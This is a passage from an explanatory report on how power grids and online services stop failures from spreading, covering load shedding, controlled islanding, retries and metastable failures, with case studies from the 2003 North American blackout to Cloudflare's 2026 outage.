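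Relays could also respond to how fast the frequency is falling, without waiting for it to reach 49 Hz. This saves time, but the relays might trip unnecessarily, because a local fault can briefly look like a steep fall in frequency. ENTSO-E would reserve such relays for grids that regularly import a lot of power.

ENTSO-E says load shedding is a last resort and will not prevent every blackout. Its simulations use a single average frequency for the whole grid, so they cannot show lines overloading or generators falling out of step.

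### When to split a grid

Load shedding may not help if generators are losing synchrony, because total supply may still match total demand. Relays will then disconnect lines one by one, and the grid may split wherever they happen to act. ENTSO-E (2023) lists reports on grid splits in 2006, 2015 and twice in 2021. Controlled islanding opens all the lines along a chosen boundary before relays act, giving each part a better chance of balancing its own supply and demand.

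Shao (2016), in *Adaptive Three-Stage Controlled Islanding to Prevent Imminent Wide-area Blackouts*, divides the problem into when to split, where to split and what to do afterwards. Splitting too early breaks up a grid that would have recovered, while splitting too late lets the instability spread. Shao's method simplifies the decision by treating the generators that are pulling ahead and the rest of the grid as a single equivalent machine. It then predicts whether the grid can absorb the extra energy before the angle between the two groups becomes too large to recover from.

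### Where to split it

Generators that speed up and slow down together should stay connected, and the grid should be split between groups that are already falling out of step with each other. But there may be many ways to separate two groups. A standard test grid with 39 nodes (called buses) has 46 lines and transformers, and each can be open or closed, which gives about 70 trillion combinations.

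Planners also have to weigh how much power flow a boundary interrupts against how closely supply matches demand inside the island. Suppose one boundary crosses two lines, with 500 MW flowing into the island on one and 500 MW flowing out on the other. Cutting both leaves the island in balance but interrupts 1,000 MW of flow, and the power may overload other lines as it takes new routes. A different boundary might cross only one line, with 300 MW flowing in. Cutting that line interrupts less flow but leaves the island 300 MW short.

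Hashemi, Panteli and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Mitigation of Cyberattack-Induced Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, try to interrupt as little flow as possible. Their method has five main steps:

1. Record the voltage angle at each generator every 10 milliseconds for one second. Score each pair of generators from 0 to 1 by how closely their angles move together, and group those with high scores.
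2. Draw the grid as a network in which each line has a weight equal to the average power measured at its two ends, ignoring direction.
3. Require generators in the same group to share an island, and generators in different groups to be in different islands. Similar rules confine any equipment that an attacker has tampered with.
4. Look for a boundary that meets these rules and crosses lines with a low total weight. The technique, spectral clustering, resembles treating the buses as equal masses joined by springs, with stiffer springs where more power flows. In the slowest vibration, tightly connected buses move together, and the boundary runs between buses that move in opposite directions.
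5. Open the breakers on every line that crosses the boundary.

In simulations on the 39-bus grid, this reduced the demand left without power by up to 47%. But the split came up to about five seconds after detection, and without shedding, the frequency in the earlier example would fall to 47.5 Hz in that time. The method is therefore better suited to cascades that build slowly, such as lines overheating one after another.

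Spectral clustering is fast but isn't guaranteed to find the best boundary. *Controlled Islanding Solution for Large-Scale Power Systems* (2018) presents a method that always finds the boundary interrupting the least power flow, for any chosen number of islands. It also lets operators specify lines that must not be cut. The paper's simulations suggest the method could be fast enough for real-time use on large grids.

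### Keeping each island alive

In *Adaptive Corrective Control Strategies for Preventing Power System Blackouts*, Wang, Shao and Vittal look instead for the boundary that leaves supply and demand closest to balance in each island. Apart from losses in the wires, an island's shortage equals the net power that was flowing in across its boundary before the split, so a program can compare boundaries without adding up every generator and customer.

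A test of this scheme on a 179-bus model of the western North American grid created two southern islands, each about 2,000 MW short of generation. One had only about a third of the other's inertia, so its frequency would fall almost three times as fast. The scheme therefore measures how fast the frequency is falling and switches to a different load-shedding plan if the fall is too fast. The simulation made the split 0.087 seconds after the fault, which leaves no time to search for a boundary, so a real system would need one ready in advance.

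The frequency, voltage and phase angle on both sides of the breaker have to match closely before an operator closes it to reconnect an island to the grid. Otherwise, the surge of power can damage generators or split the grid again.

### Tokyo's island

TEPCO has had an islanding scheme for central Tokyo since at least 2001. At 7:38 a.m. on 14 August 2006, a crane on a barge hit both circuits of a major transmission line, and about 1,217,000 homes and offices lost power, according to TEPCO's *Submission of "Report on Equipment Damage"* (2006). The Shinagawa power station kept supplying parts of five central wards, which Imai's *Tokyo Blackout August 14, 2006* (2010) attributes to the islanding scheme. But morning demand kept rising, and at 7:58 the island could no longer balance supply and demand. The power station shut down automatically, and another 174,000 customers lost power.

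By then, more than half of the customers who had lost power at 7:38 had it back, judging by the timeline in TEPCO's *Process of Restoration of Power Supply Stopped by Damaged Koto Lines* (2006). The substations that had supplied the island were working again by 8:37. If repairs would have taken as long without the island, the island spared about an eighth of all affected customers 20 minutes of a blackout that would otherwise have lasted up to an hour. Disconnecting a few of these customers as demand rose might have kept the rest supplied for longer.

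Restoring supply from the substations took about an hour. A follow-up report on measures against large blackouts by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (2007) notes that operators had to check the balance of supply and demand while switching districts to other routes, to avoid destabilising the whole grid.

TEPCO has since reported on a device that automatically reconnects an island to the grid. Its developers, Yasuda, Nishi and colleagues (2010), say that TEPCO installed several in the Tokyo area and that reliability there improved a great deal. Such a device could have saved the 2006 island if there was a live line available and the device had reconnected the island to it within 20 minutes.

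## Have load shedding and islanding kept blackouts small?

Load shedding and separation have stopped several cascades before they took down a whole grid. The clearest success came in Europe in 2006, when more than 15 million households lost power but supply was back to normal in every country within two hours. The same mechanisms did not prevent blackouts in New York City and most of Ontario in 2003, or in Spain and Portugal in 2025. In Texas in 2021 they saved the grid, but at least 210 people died, most of them because of the power cuts.

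### Ohio to New York, August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, several high-voltage lines around Cleveland, Ohio, touched trees and disconnected. The blackout that followed affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States waited two days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

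The trouble became a fast cascade at 4:05:57 p.m., when a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, a main route for power into northern Ohio. The Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, found no fault on the line at the time. Relays of this type divide the line's voltage by its current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low ratio normally indicates a fault. But a badly overloaded line can also have a low ratio. If the voltage drops to 80% of normal and the current doubles, the ratio falls to 40% of its usual value, which a distant short circuit could also produce. Backup relays, known as "zone 3" relays, are the most prone to this error because engineers set them to respond to faults far beyond their own line.

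In the next five minutes, zone 3 relays and others with similar settings disconnected another 13 important lines in Ohio and Michigan. The relays all worked as their owners had set them, but each disconnection overloaded more lines. The investigators called these relays the "common mode of failure" that sped up the spread.

An overloaded line can keep carrying power for a while. One line in the area carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it disconnected. The investigators thought that without the relays, the others might have lasted as long as 20 to 30 minutes each, and operators might have had time to cut off some customers in Ohio. Disconnecting 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed might have prevented the whole blackout. That is about a fortieth of the demand eventually affected. But the area had no automatic shedding triggered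 by low voltage, and its frequency relays were not triggered because the frequency was still normal.

At 4:10:38 p.m. northern Ohio lost its last major line to the east. Power could then reach Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit only by going around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped to 3,700 MW. The surge also crossed the long lines between Pennsylvania and New York, where it resembled a fault, so relays disconnected the lines. Less than seven seconds after the surge began, the northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid.

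This time the error helped, because the kind of relay response that had spread the failure through Ohio also stopped it at the Pennsylvania border. Nearly 90% of the demand on the eastern grid was outside the blackout area and kept its power. Nobody had chosen the boundary, which followed long, heavily loaded lines because a surge sets off their relays most easily.

### Why some islands survived

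The separated northeast had been importing power, so it was immediately short of supply. Within seconds it broke up into smaller islands, which fared very differently.

| Island | Position at the break-up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New England and eastern Canada | New England had been exporting about 600 MW to New York | Most customers kept their power |
| Western New York | Had large hydroelectric stations, including two from Ontario | Kept about half its demand supplied |
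| Eastern New York, with New York City | Had been importing | Shed 7,115 MW, then mostly blacked out |
| Most of Ontario | Cut off from two of its large hydroelectric stations | Shed 7,800 MW, then blacked out |

The company that supplies New York City automatically disconnected more than 40% of its demand, but the city still went dark, mainly because power stations were shutting down at the same time. More than 500 generating units stopped during the blackout, 84% of them after the islands had formed. Some had needlessly sensitive protection, such as relays that disconnected generators when the voltage fell to 90% of normal. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force saw no justification for a setting above 80%. Other generators had frequency settings that did not leave enough time for load shedding to work. The frequency keeps falling briefly after customers are disconnected, and a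 generator that shuts down in that interval cancels the benefit.

In western New York, by contrast, the region's own load shedding and the extra power from Ontario's hydroelectric stations pushed the frequency up to 63.4 Hz, and the region's nuclear units disconnected. The island still survived, and operators later used it as a base for restoring New York and Ontario. The disturbance barely affected Québec, which connects to its neighbours through direct-current links. These links carry power without tying the frequencies together.

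The investigators also used simulations to test whether an automatic scheme could have split the grid before the surge arrived. They concluded that it could not have worked, because no measurement that day would have triggered it in time, and the split itself might have set off power swings as damaging as the surge. This is a serious objection to controlled islanding in a fast cascade, but a weaker one where operators have minutes to act, as they might have had in Ohio with different relay settings.

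### Europe in three pieces, November 2006

The European disturbance began on the evening of 4 November 2006, when the German grid company E.ON Netz switched off a double line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. Its staff judged from experience, without calculating, that the grid could still withstand the loss of another line. *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, by UCTE, the association of continental grid operators that preceded ENTSO-E, found that the grid could not have withstood such a loss.

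Half an hour later, the current on another line was close to the level at which its relay would disconnect it. E.ON Netz changed the connections in a substation, expecting to reduce the current by about 80 amperes. The change increased it by 67 amperes, and the line disconnected two seconds later. About 15 seconds after that, at 10:10:28 p.m., so many other lines had disconnected that the continental grid was in three pieces.

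| Area | Imbalance after the split | Extreme frequency | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, from Portugal to part of Germany | 8,940 MW short | About 49 Hz | Relays disconnected customers and pumps |
| North-east | More than 10,000 MW too much | About 51.4 Hz | Wind farms disconnected |
| South-east | About 770 MW short | About 49.8 Hz | Reserves covered the shortage |

In the west, the grid operators shed about 17,000 MW of customer demand and 1,600 MW of pumps, roughly twice the original shortage. They needed the extra because 10,900 MW of generation also disconnected, most of it from small plants on local networks. Many of these plants had to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz, so they disconnected before customer shedding began near 49 Hz.

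The shedding very probably prevented a much larger blackout. The two losses totalled nearly 20,000 MW, and the fastest reserves in the west could supply only about 2,000 MW. Without shedding, the frequency would have kept falling towards the level at which large power stations also disconnect. Instead, it stopped falling after 11 seconds and was close to normal within about 20 minutes.

The north-east came closer to a second failure. Its wind farms had helped by disconnecting, but once conditions improved they reconnected automatically, adding power to an area that still had too much. Grid operators could not control them. Flows from Germany into Poland and the Czech Republic rose until some lines carried more than 120% of their limit, and UCTE saw a real danger of another split.

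Engineers needed eight attempts to reconnect the west and north-east. The first seven failed between 10:34 and 10:47 p.m. because the frequencies were still too far apart for the lines chosen. The eighth attempt, on a shorter line closer to power stations in the west, succeeded. Engineers then reconnected another dozen lines in about six minutes, which strengthened the link before new swings could break it. The whole grid was synchronized again 38 minutes after the split.

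These favourable results were partly due to luck. The western area was huge and had lost only about 5% of its supply at the split, so its frequency took eight seconds to fall by 1 Hz. Only one large power station there disconnected.

### Texas, February 2021

In Texas, the grid failed slowly enough for people to decide how much demand to disconnect. An Arctic cold front had frozen power stations and gas wells while heating demand was at a record. The grid's frequency began to fall shortly after midnight on 15 February. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, ordered the first 1,000 MW of cuts at 1:20 a.m., but generators kept failing.

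Many of the generators still running had relays that would disconnect them if the frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator and the reliability body, found that about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. Further load shedding raised the frequency back above 59.4 Hz after a little more than four minutes.

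Coleman's *2021 Cold Weather* reports that the frequency fell to a low of 59.3 Hz, just above the level at which automatic relays would have started disconnecting customers. If it had stayed at 59.35 Hz for nine minutes, thousands of megawatts of generation would have disconnected before the relays cut off any customers. The operators' orders covered this gap in the automatic protection.

ERCOT had saved the grid, but it still had far too little power. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half the record winter demand, was unavailable. The cuts it ordered peaked at 20,000 MW and lasted almost three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, in places where it stayed below freezing for six. The dead included people who froze, people whose medical conditions worsened in the cold, and people poisoned by carbon monoxide. One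 woman and her seven-year-old daughter died from the exhaust of a car running in their garage.

The cuts were supposed to rotate so that each district would lose power only briefly. This became difficult because operators had to leave at least 25% of demand connected for the automatic relays to shed if the frequency fell again, and they also had to spare hospitals and other critical users. If those critical users account for another 10%, the remaining 65% of demand has to share the cuts. When the cuts reach 28%, the top of the range on the first two days, each district in that 65% has to be dark 43% of the time even with perfect rotation. In practice, the rotation was imperfect, and some districts stayed dark while others kept their power.

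Limiting the size of a grid failure does not necessarily limit the harm. The Texas cuts were less than a third as large in megawatts as the 2003 blackout, but that measure leaves out most of the harm to the people affected. A house without heat in freezing weather does not stay safe for long, and the danger grows each night. Still, a complete collapse would probably have been much worse, because ERCOT would have had to restart the whole grid with many of its power stations frozen.

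The cuts also made the shortage somewhat worse. Most gas wells and processing plants were not on the lists of critical users, so some lost power and stopped supplying fuel to power stations. Loss of power accounted for 23.5% of the fall in gas production, but FERC and NERC could not tell how much of that came from the ordered cuts and how much from storm damage to power lines. The cuts cannot have been the main cause, because 60% of the gas-fired units that ran short of fuel had done so before the first order.

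The separation that would have stopped a Texas blackout from spreading also kept out most of the help from neighbouring grids. Texas can import only a little over 1,000 MW from them, because its only connections to them are small direct-current links. The neighbouring Southwest Power Pool had a similar problem, with about 20,000 MW unavailable, or 46% of its own record winter demand. But it imported up to about 6,500 MW from the east, and its cuts peaked at 2,718 MW and lasted a little over four hours in total. The two grids differed in other ways, such as in spare capacity, so imports may not explain all of the difference between their cuts.

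### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. In a press briefing, ENTSO-E (2026) called it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

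Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Long lines that carry little power produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and special equipment can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. If the voltage rises too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage. The lines that carried their output then carry less, and any reactive power the generators were absorbing stays on the grid. Both effects raise the voltage at the generators still connected.

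Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* says that an uncontrolled rise in voltage began at 12:32. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected near Granada. Less than half a minute later, Spain and Portugal had blacked out.

Under-frequency load shedding could not stop this cascade at the start, because it responds to frequency, not voltage. While Spain and Portugal were still in step with the rest of Europe, power from abroad replaced what they had lost, and the frequency stayed near normal. By the time it fell far enough to set off the relays, generators were disconnecting in large numbers and the peninsula was falling out of step. The relays then cut off customers, as designed, which reduced the shortage of power. But this also reduced the flow on the lines even further and removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, both of which tend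 to raise the voltage. The shedding therefore probably made the voltage problem worse, though the collapse was so fast that it may not have changed the outcome.

Disconnecting customers early would have helped in Ohio in 2003 because it raises the voltage, which was too low there. In Spain the voltage was already too high, so disconnecting customers was counterproductive. A grid therefore needs a separate defence against high voltage, such as generators that absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. The expert panel's final report on the Spanish blackout, as summarised by ENTSO-E (2026), lists many interacting causes, including gaps in voltage and reactive power control, oscillations, differences in how operators regulated voltage, and rapid reductions in generators' output. No single failure explains the blackout, which makes it close to what Perrow meant by a normal accident.

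Separation protected France. At 12:33:21, relays detected that the Iberian and French grids were out of step and opened the alternating-current lines across the Pyrenees. A small area of south-west France had brief disturbances, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*, and the rest of Europe had none. The cascade stopped at the border, but everything on the Iberian side failed, as in the model of ten separate groups. Because the grids in France and Morocco were still live, Spain could use their power to restart its own.

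### Data centres that left together, July 2024

Large electricity users also have their own circuit breakers. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230,000-volt line in Virginia caused six brief dips in voltage within 82 seconds, as automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line. About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand then switched to backup power almost at once, although no grid operator had ordered this and the grid had enough power to supply the data centres.

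NERC reviewed the incident in January 2025 and found that the data centres' own protection systems had moved them to backup power. Some of these systems count voltage dips, and after three within a minute they keep the site on backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. This is a sensible precaution for a single data centre, because repeated dips may mean that worse is coming. But many sites had similar settings and experienced the same dips, so they all disconnected from the grid together. The same problem arose in the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading firms stopped their systems at the same time.

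The sudden loss of demand raised both frequency and voltage, and operators had to take equipment out of service to bring the voltage back down. The grid stayed stable, but the Iberian blackout has since shown how dangerous a rise in voltage can be. Operators might have prevented the 2003 blackout by disconnecting the same amount of demand, 1,500 MW, around Cleveland at the right time, but in Virginia no operator chose the time or place.

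In September 2025 NERC issued an alert with recommendations on how grid companies should study, connect and operate such large users. One remedy is to require data centres to stay connected through short dips and to use different settings from one another, so that they don't all disconnect or reconnect at the same moment. After 2006, UCTE similarly recommended that small power plants meet the same standards as large ones during swings in frequency and voltage.

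### What the surviving grids had in common

| Case | Trigger | Speed | Gap in coverage | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Apparent line faults, then low frequency | Minutes in Ohio, then seconds | No low-voltage shedding around Cleveland | Up to two days in the US, longer in Ontario |
| Europe, 2006 | Low frequency | 11 seconds to stop the fall | Small plants that operators could not control | Under two hours |
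| Texas, 2021 | Operators' orders | Minutes | Gas facilities not listed as critical | Almost three days of cuts |
| Data centres, 2024 | Repeated voltage dips | Under two minutes | Users' own protection | By hand at some sites |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | High voltage, then low frequency | Under half a minute for the final collapse | No effective defence against high voltage | 12 to 16 hours |

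In every case where the blackout stayed small, demand fell at least as fast as supply. Western Europe lost a lot of generation in 2006, but its large power stations stayed connected, and its relays could disconnect customers fast enough to offset the loss of the small ones. New England had little shortfall to make up in 2003 because it had been exporting power. Texas lost more generation than either, but over hours, which gave operators time to order cuts. In New York City, generators went offline faster than the relays could disconnect customers, and in Spain and Portugal, each disconnection of customers could force more generators offline. The settings that keep power stations connected during a disturbance therefore matter as much as the number of customers the relays can cut off.

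Load shedding has a better record than planned islanding. In the useful separations of 2003, 2006 and 2025, the grid split where relays disconnected lines under stress, not along a boundary that a program had calculated during the emergency. Whether each resulting island had enough power was partly luck. Planners can improve the odds by deciding in advance where a grid should break and keeping enough generation on each side, but this means running some power stations when cheaper imports are available.

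## How do online services stop failures from spreading, and does it work?

Disconnecting customers from a power grid removes their demand, but turning users away from an online service brings less relief because users and their software usually retry failed requests. A fault that lasts minutes can therefore cause an overload that lasts hours. Operators respond by limiting requests, separating groups of customers and releasing changes gradually. Separation has kept some recent outages mostly to one region. Limits on requests have also helped, but in several large outages engineers had to impose them by hand after the trouble started. Some automatic safeguards made things worse.

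### How retries keep a fault going

Retrying a single request makes sense. If a server was restarting or the network lost a message, the second attempt will probably work. But when several layers of software all retry, the requests multiply. Suppose a shopping app calls a web server, which calls an ordering service, which calls a database that has stopped responding. If each of the three callers makes four attempts, one tap in the app can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database.

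Even one retry per request can turn a brief fault into a lasting one. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Another program then temporarily takes up part of the server's capacity.

| Stage | Requests from users per second | Total with retries | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
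| Normal operation | 700 | 700 | 1,000 |
| The other program is running | 700 | 1,400 | 600 |
| The other program has stopped | 700 | 1,400 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the server has regained its full capacity but stays overloaded, because requests wait in its queue for so long that callers give up and send them again. The server then spends nearly all its time answering old requests that callers have already abandoned.

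*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "metastable failure" for this pattern, in which an overload outlasts its cause because a feedback loop sustains it. Huang and colleagues calculate a safe level of load, below which a system always recovers once the cause has gone. It is the normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the feedback can worsen the overload. With one retry per request the load can double, so the server in the example is safe below 500 requests a second. To end the overload, its operator has to turn away more than 200 of the 700 requests a second that the server used to handle easily. With two retries the safe level drops to 333, and with unlimited retries no level is safe.

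Most operators knowingly run above the safe level because it is much cheaper. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support a service receiving 3,000 if a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. Its answers then arrive too late to refill the cache, so the overload continues.

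### How common metastable failures are

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 likely cases. They added one they knew about from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, though one at IBM lasted more than three days. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs triggered about 45% of the failures, and surges in load triggered about 35%.

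At least 4 of the 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, were metastable. This is the most informative figure, because the others come from a collection of cases without a clear total and so don't show what share of all outages is metastable. Engineers recovered by shedding load in more than half of the collected cases. That share is probably inflated, because the researchers used load shedding as one of the signs of a metastable failure when they chose the cases.

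Shedding load can also fall short, as it did in the Twitter case. During a load test on a busy day, longer queues used up memory, so the software spent more time freeing it, which made the queues longer still. The success rate stopped falling only after engineers had cut the load enough, but it stayed below target for many minutes, until they restarted the service. By contrast, a database cluster running at only 10% to 30% of capacity recovered from a severe overload without help, as the theory predicts.

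Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues argue in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that operators can't find such weaknesses before an outage through testing alone, because there are far too many combinations of load and settings to try.

### Limits on requests and retries

Most rate limits use the token bucket algorithm. Suppose a bucket holds up to 500 tokens and gains 100 a second. Each request uses one token, and the service refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A customer can then send a burst of 500 requests but only 100 a second in the long run, or at most 1,500 in any ten seconds. But a fixed limit doesn't adjust to the condition of the server. If a fault cuts the server's capacity to 60 requests a second, the bucket still lets through 100 a second.

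A token bucket can also limit retries. If a caller gains a tenth of a token for each successful request and uses a whole one for each retry, retries add at most about 10% to the load, apart from those made with tokens saved earlier. The server in the example would then receive about 770 requests a second instead of 1,400, and would recover once it regained full capacity.

Callers can also wait longer before each retry, such as one second, then two, then four, and add a random amount to each delay so that they don't all retry at once. If 60,000 phones lose their connection at the same moment and all reconnect exactly 30 seconds later, the service receives 60,000 requests at once. If each phone instead picks a random moment within a minute, the service receives about 1,000 requests a second. But waiting only postpones the extra requests. If 700 new users arrive every second and each retries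 once after ten seconds, the load still reaches 1,400 requests a second.

When these measures aren't enough, the service has to refuse some work. It makes sense to refuse the least urgent work first, such as overnight reports, and to refuse it before starting on it.

A software circuit breaker makes the calling program stop sending requests to a failing service. Its states are named after those of an electrical breaker, so "closed" means that requests get through.

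1. Closed: requests pass normally while the breaker counts failures.
2. Open: after, say, half of the last 100 requests have failed, the breaker blocks all requests for 30 seconds. Callers immediately get an error or an older stored answer.
3. Half-open: the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens for another 30 seconds.

This gives a struggling service time to clear its queue, and the trial requests restart it more gently than letting all the traffic back at once. But the threshold is hard to choose. If a database spreads its customers over ten machines and one fails, a tenth of requests fail. A breaker that opens at a 5% failure rate would also cut off the nine healthy machines, a false halt, while one that opens at 50% would do nothing.

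### A limiter that prolonged outages

Route flap damping, which engineers introduced to internet routing in the 1990s, is a well-documented case of a limiter with the wrong threshold. Networks exchange lists of the addresses they can reach, and a faulty link can make a route disappear and return repeatedly. Each change forces routers around the world to recalculate their paths. Damping makes a router ignore an unstable route for a while.

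The router keeps a penalty score for each route. With one common set of defaults, the score rises by 1,000 when the route disappears and by 500 when its path changes, and it halves every 15 minutes. The router ignores the route once the score passes 2,000 and accepts it again when the score falls below 750.

In 2002, Zhuoqing Morley Mao and colleagues showed that a route that failed only once could stay blocked for up to an hour. When a route fails, distant routers switch from one alternative path to another until they have tried them all and none works. Neighbouring routers treat these switches as signs of an unstable route. Four changes of path followed by a disappearance raise the route's instability score to 3,000. A router then ignores the route for 30 minutes, until the score has halved twice, even if the link is working again within a minute. Well-connected networks were affected most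 because they had more alternative paths to try.

Many operators switched damping off, and in 2006 RIPE, a forum of European network operators, advised against using it. Later measurements by Cristel Pelsser and colleagues suggested that a higher threshold would solve most of the problem, and in 2014 the internet's standards body recommended a threshold of at least 6,000. At 6,000, the single failure in the example no longer triggers damping, but a route that disappears every two minutes still does, on its ninth disappearance, about 16 minutes after the first. The original threshold was too low because its designers had not allowed for how many messages one failure can produce.

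### Amazon's fourteen hours

In the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers fixed the original fault in under three hours, but full recovery took more than 14. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two automated programs interfered with each other at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and deleted the internet addresses of a widely used database in northern Virginia. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

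While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its leases on many of them. A lease is a temporary claim that the system has to keep renewing, and without one it cannot start new virtual servers on a machine. When the database came back, the system tried to renew all the leases, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely fits the definition of metastable failure. Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting the managing computers to clear their queues, and by 5:28 a.m. all the leases were back.

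Then an automatic safeguard caused a second problem. New virtual servers were starting before their network connections worked, so they failed their health checks, the regular tests that decide whether a machine should receive traffic. The results alternated between failure and success, which overloaded the checking system and delayed the checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which took working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the failover.

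Limiting requests helped in the last stage of the recovery. AWS's service for running customers' programs on demand was short of machines, so engineers slowed background jobs to leave room for requests that people were waiting on. They loosened the limits gradually and had cleared the backlog by 2:15 p.m.

AWS promised two repairs. One caps how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove when health checks fail. The other adjusts the limit on incoming work according to the length of the queue, which addresses the weakness of a fixed token bucket. Both seem to address the right problems, but no comparable public outage has tested them. As of July 2026, AWS had published no summary of a later outage. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists two at AWS, but drone strikes caused one and a cooling failure caused the other.

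### Cells and regions

An operator can also divide customers into cells, each with its own copy of the service. With 20 equal cells, a fault that stays inside one affects 5% of customers. As in the earlier model of ten groups, a failure can still spread between cells through any part they share. Cells also cost money because each needs its own spare capacity.

Cloud providers separate their regions in a similar way. When AWS had an outage in northern Virginia in October 2025, copies of DynamoDB data in other regions kept working. But for an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because the software looked up their user groups in northern Virginia.

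A failure in Oregon on 20 August 2026 was better contained. Google Cloud (2026) reports that maintenance on fibre-optic cables unexpectedly reduced the capacity between its data centres there. Automatic rerouting failed to spread the traffic properly, and retries added to the congestion. Dozens of services in the region had errors and delays for 2 hours and 22 minutes, but services in other regions were unaffected. Engineers moved traffic out of the region and brought it back in stages once cable capacity had recovered.

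### Changes that reach every machine at once

Separating regions does little good if an operator sends the same faulty change to all of them. Operators therefore usually release a new version gradually, to perhaps 1% of machines first, then to 10% and then to the rest, and an automatic system restores the old version if errors rise. Three companies that released their software this way, or let customers delay it, still had major outages because they sent out data files and settings much faster.

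On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file, meant to help detect new attacks, to Windows computers around the world. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's software, but not files of this kind. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The company has since begun releasing these files in stages.

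Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 followed a similar course. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that on 29 May it began releasing, one region at a time, new code for checking customers' quotas. The fault didn't show during the release because the faulty code would run only after a certain policy change. When that change went out on 12 June, the software crashed in every region because Google's policy data is shared worldwide. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had a kill switch in place within 40, according to Cybersecurity News.

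Most regions recovered within two hours, but in a large region in the central United States, the crashed programs all restarted at once and overloaded the database they needed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) quotes Google's admission that the programs lacked randomised delays between attempts. Engineers had to limit how many programs could start at a time.

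Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. A change to a database doubled the size of a file that helps to identify automated visitors, which Cloudflare sends to every machine on its network every few minutes. The file normally lists about 60 characteristics, and the software that read it had a limit of 200 to limit memory use. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the new file exceeded this limit and the software crashed instead of keeping the old file. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

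Some of Cloudflare's other tools made the outage worse. Its debugging systems used a lot of computing power to record the errors, which slowed the traffic that still got through. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that had also failed. After engineers restored the old file, a backlog of logins and retries overloaded the control panel for most of another hour.

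In all these outages, full recovery took much longer than removing the original fault.

| Outage | Time to remove the original fault | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | About ten days for 99% of machines |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | About 40 minutes | Under two hours in most regions, longer in one |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
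| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | 5 hours 38 minutes |

### Cloudflare's attempt to fail smaller

Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after its first. It had rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw, and 28% of the applications on its network failed for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to release changes to settings as carefully as it releases software, and to review what each part of the network does when another fails.

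The work caused an outage before it was finished. On 20 February 2026, a new automatic task was supposed to withdraw blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. Cloudflare (2026) says the task replaced a risky manual process as part of the same plan. An error made the task treat an empty value as an instruction to withdraw everything. It removed about 1,100 address blocks, a quarter of those in the service, and recovery took six hours, according to Haranas. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a measure to improve reliability had contributed to the failure. Perrow had made the same objection to safeguards in general.

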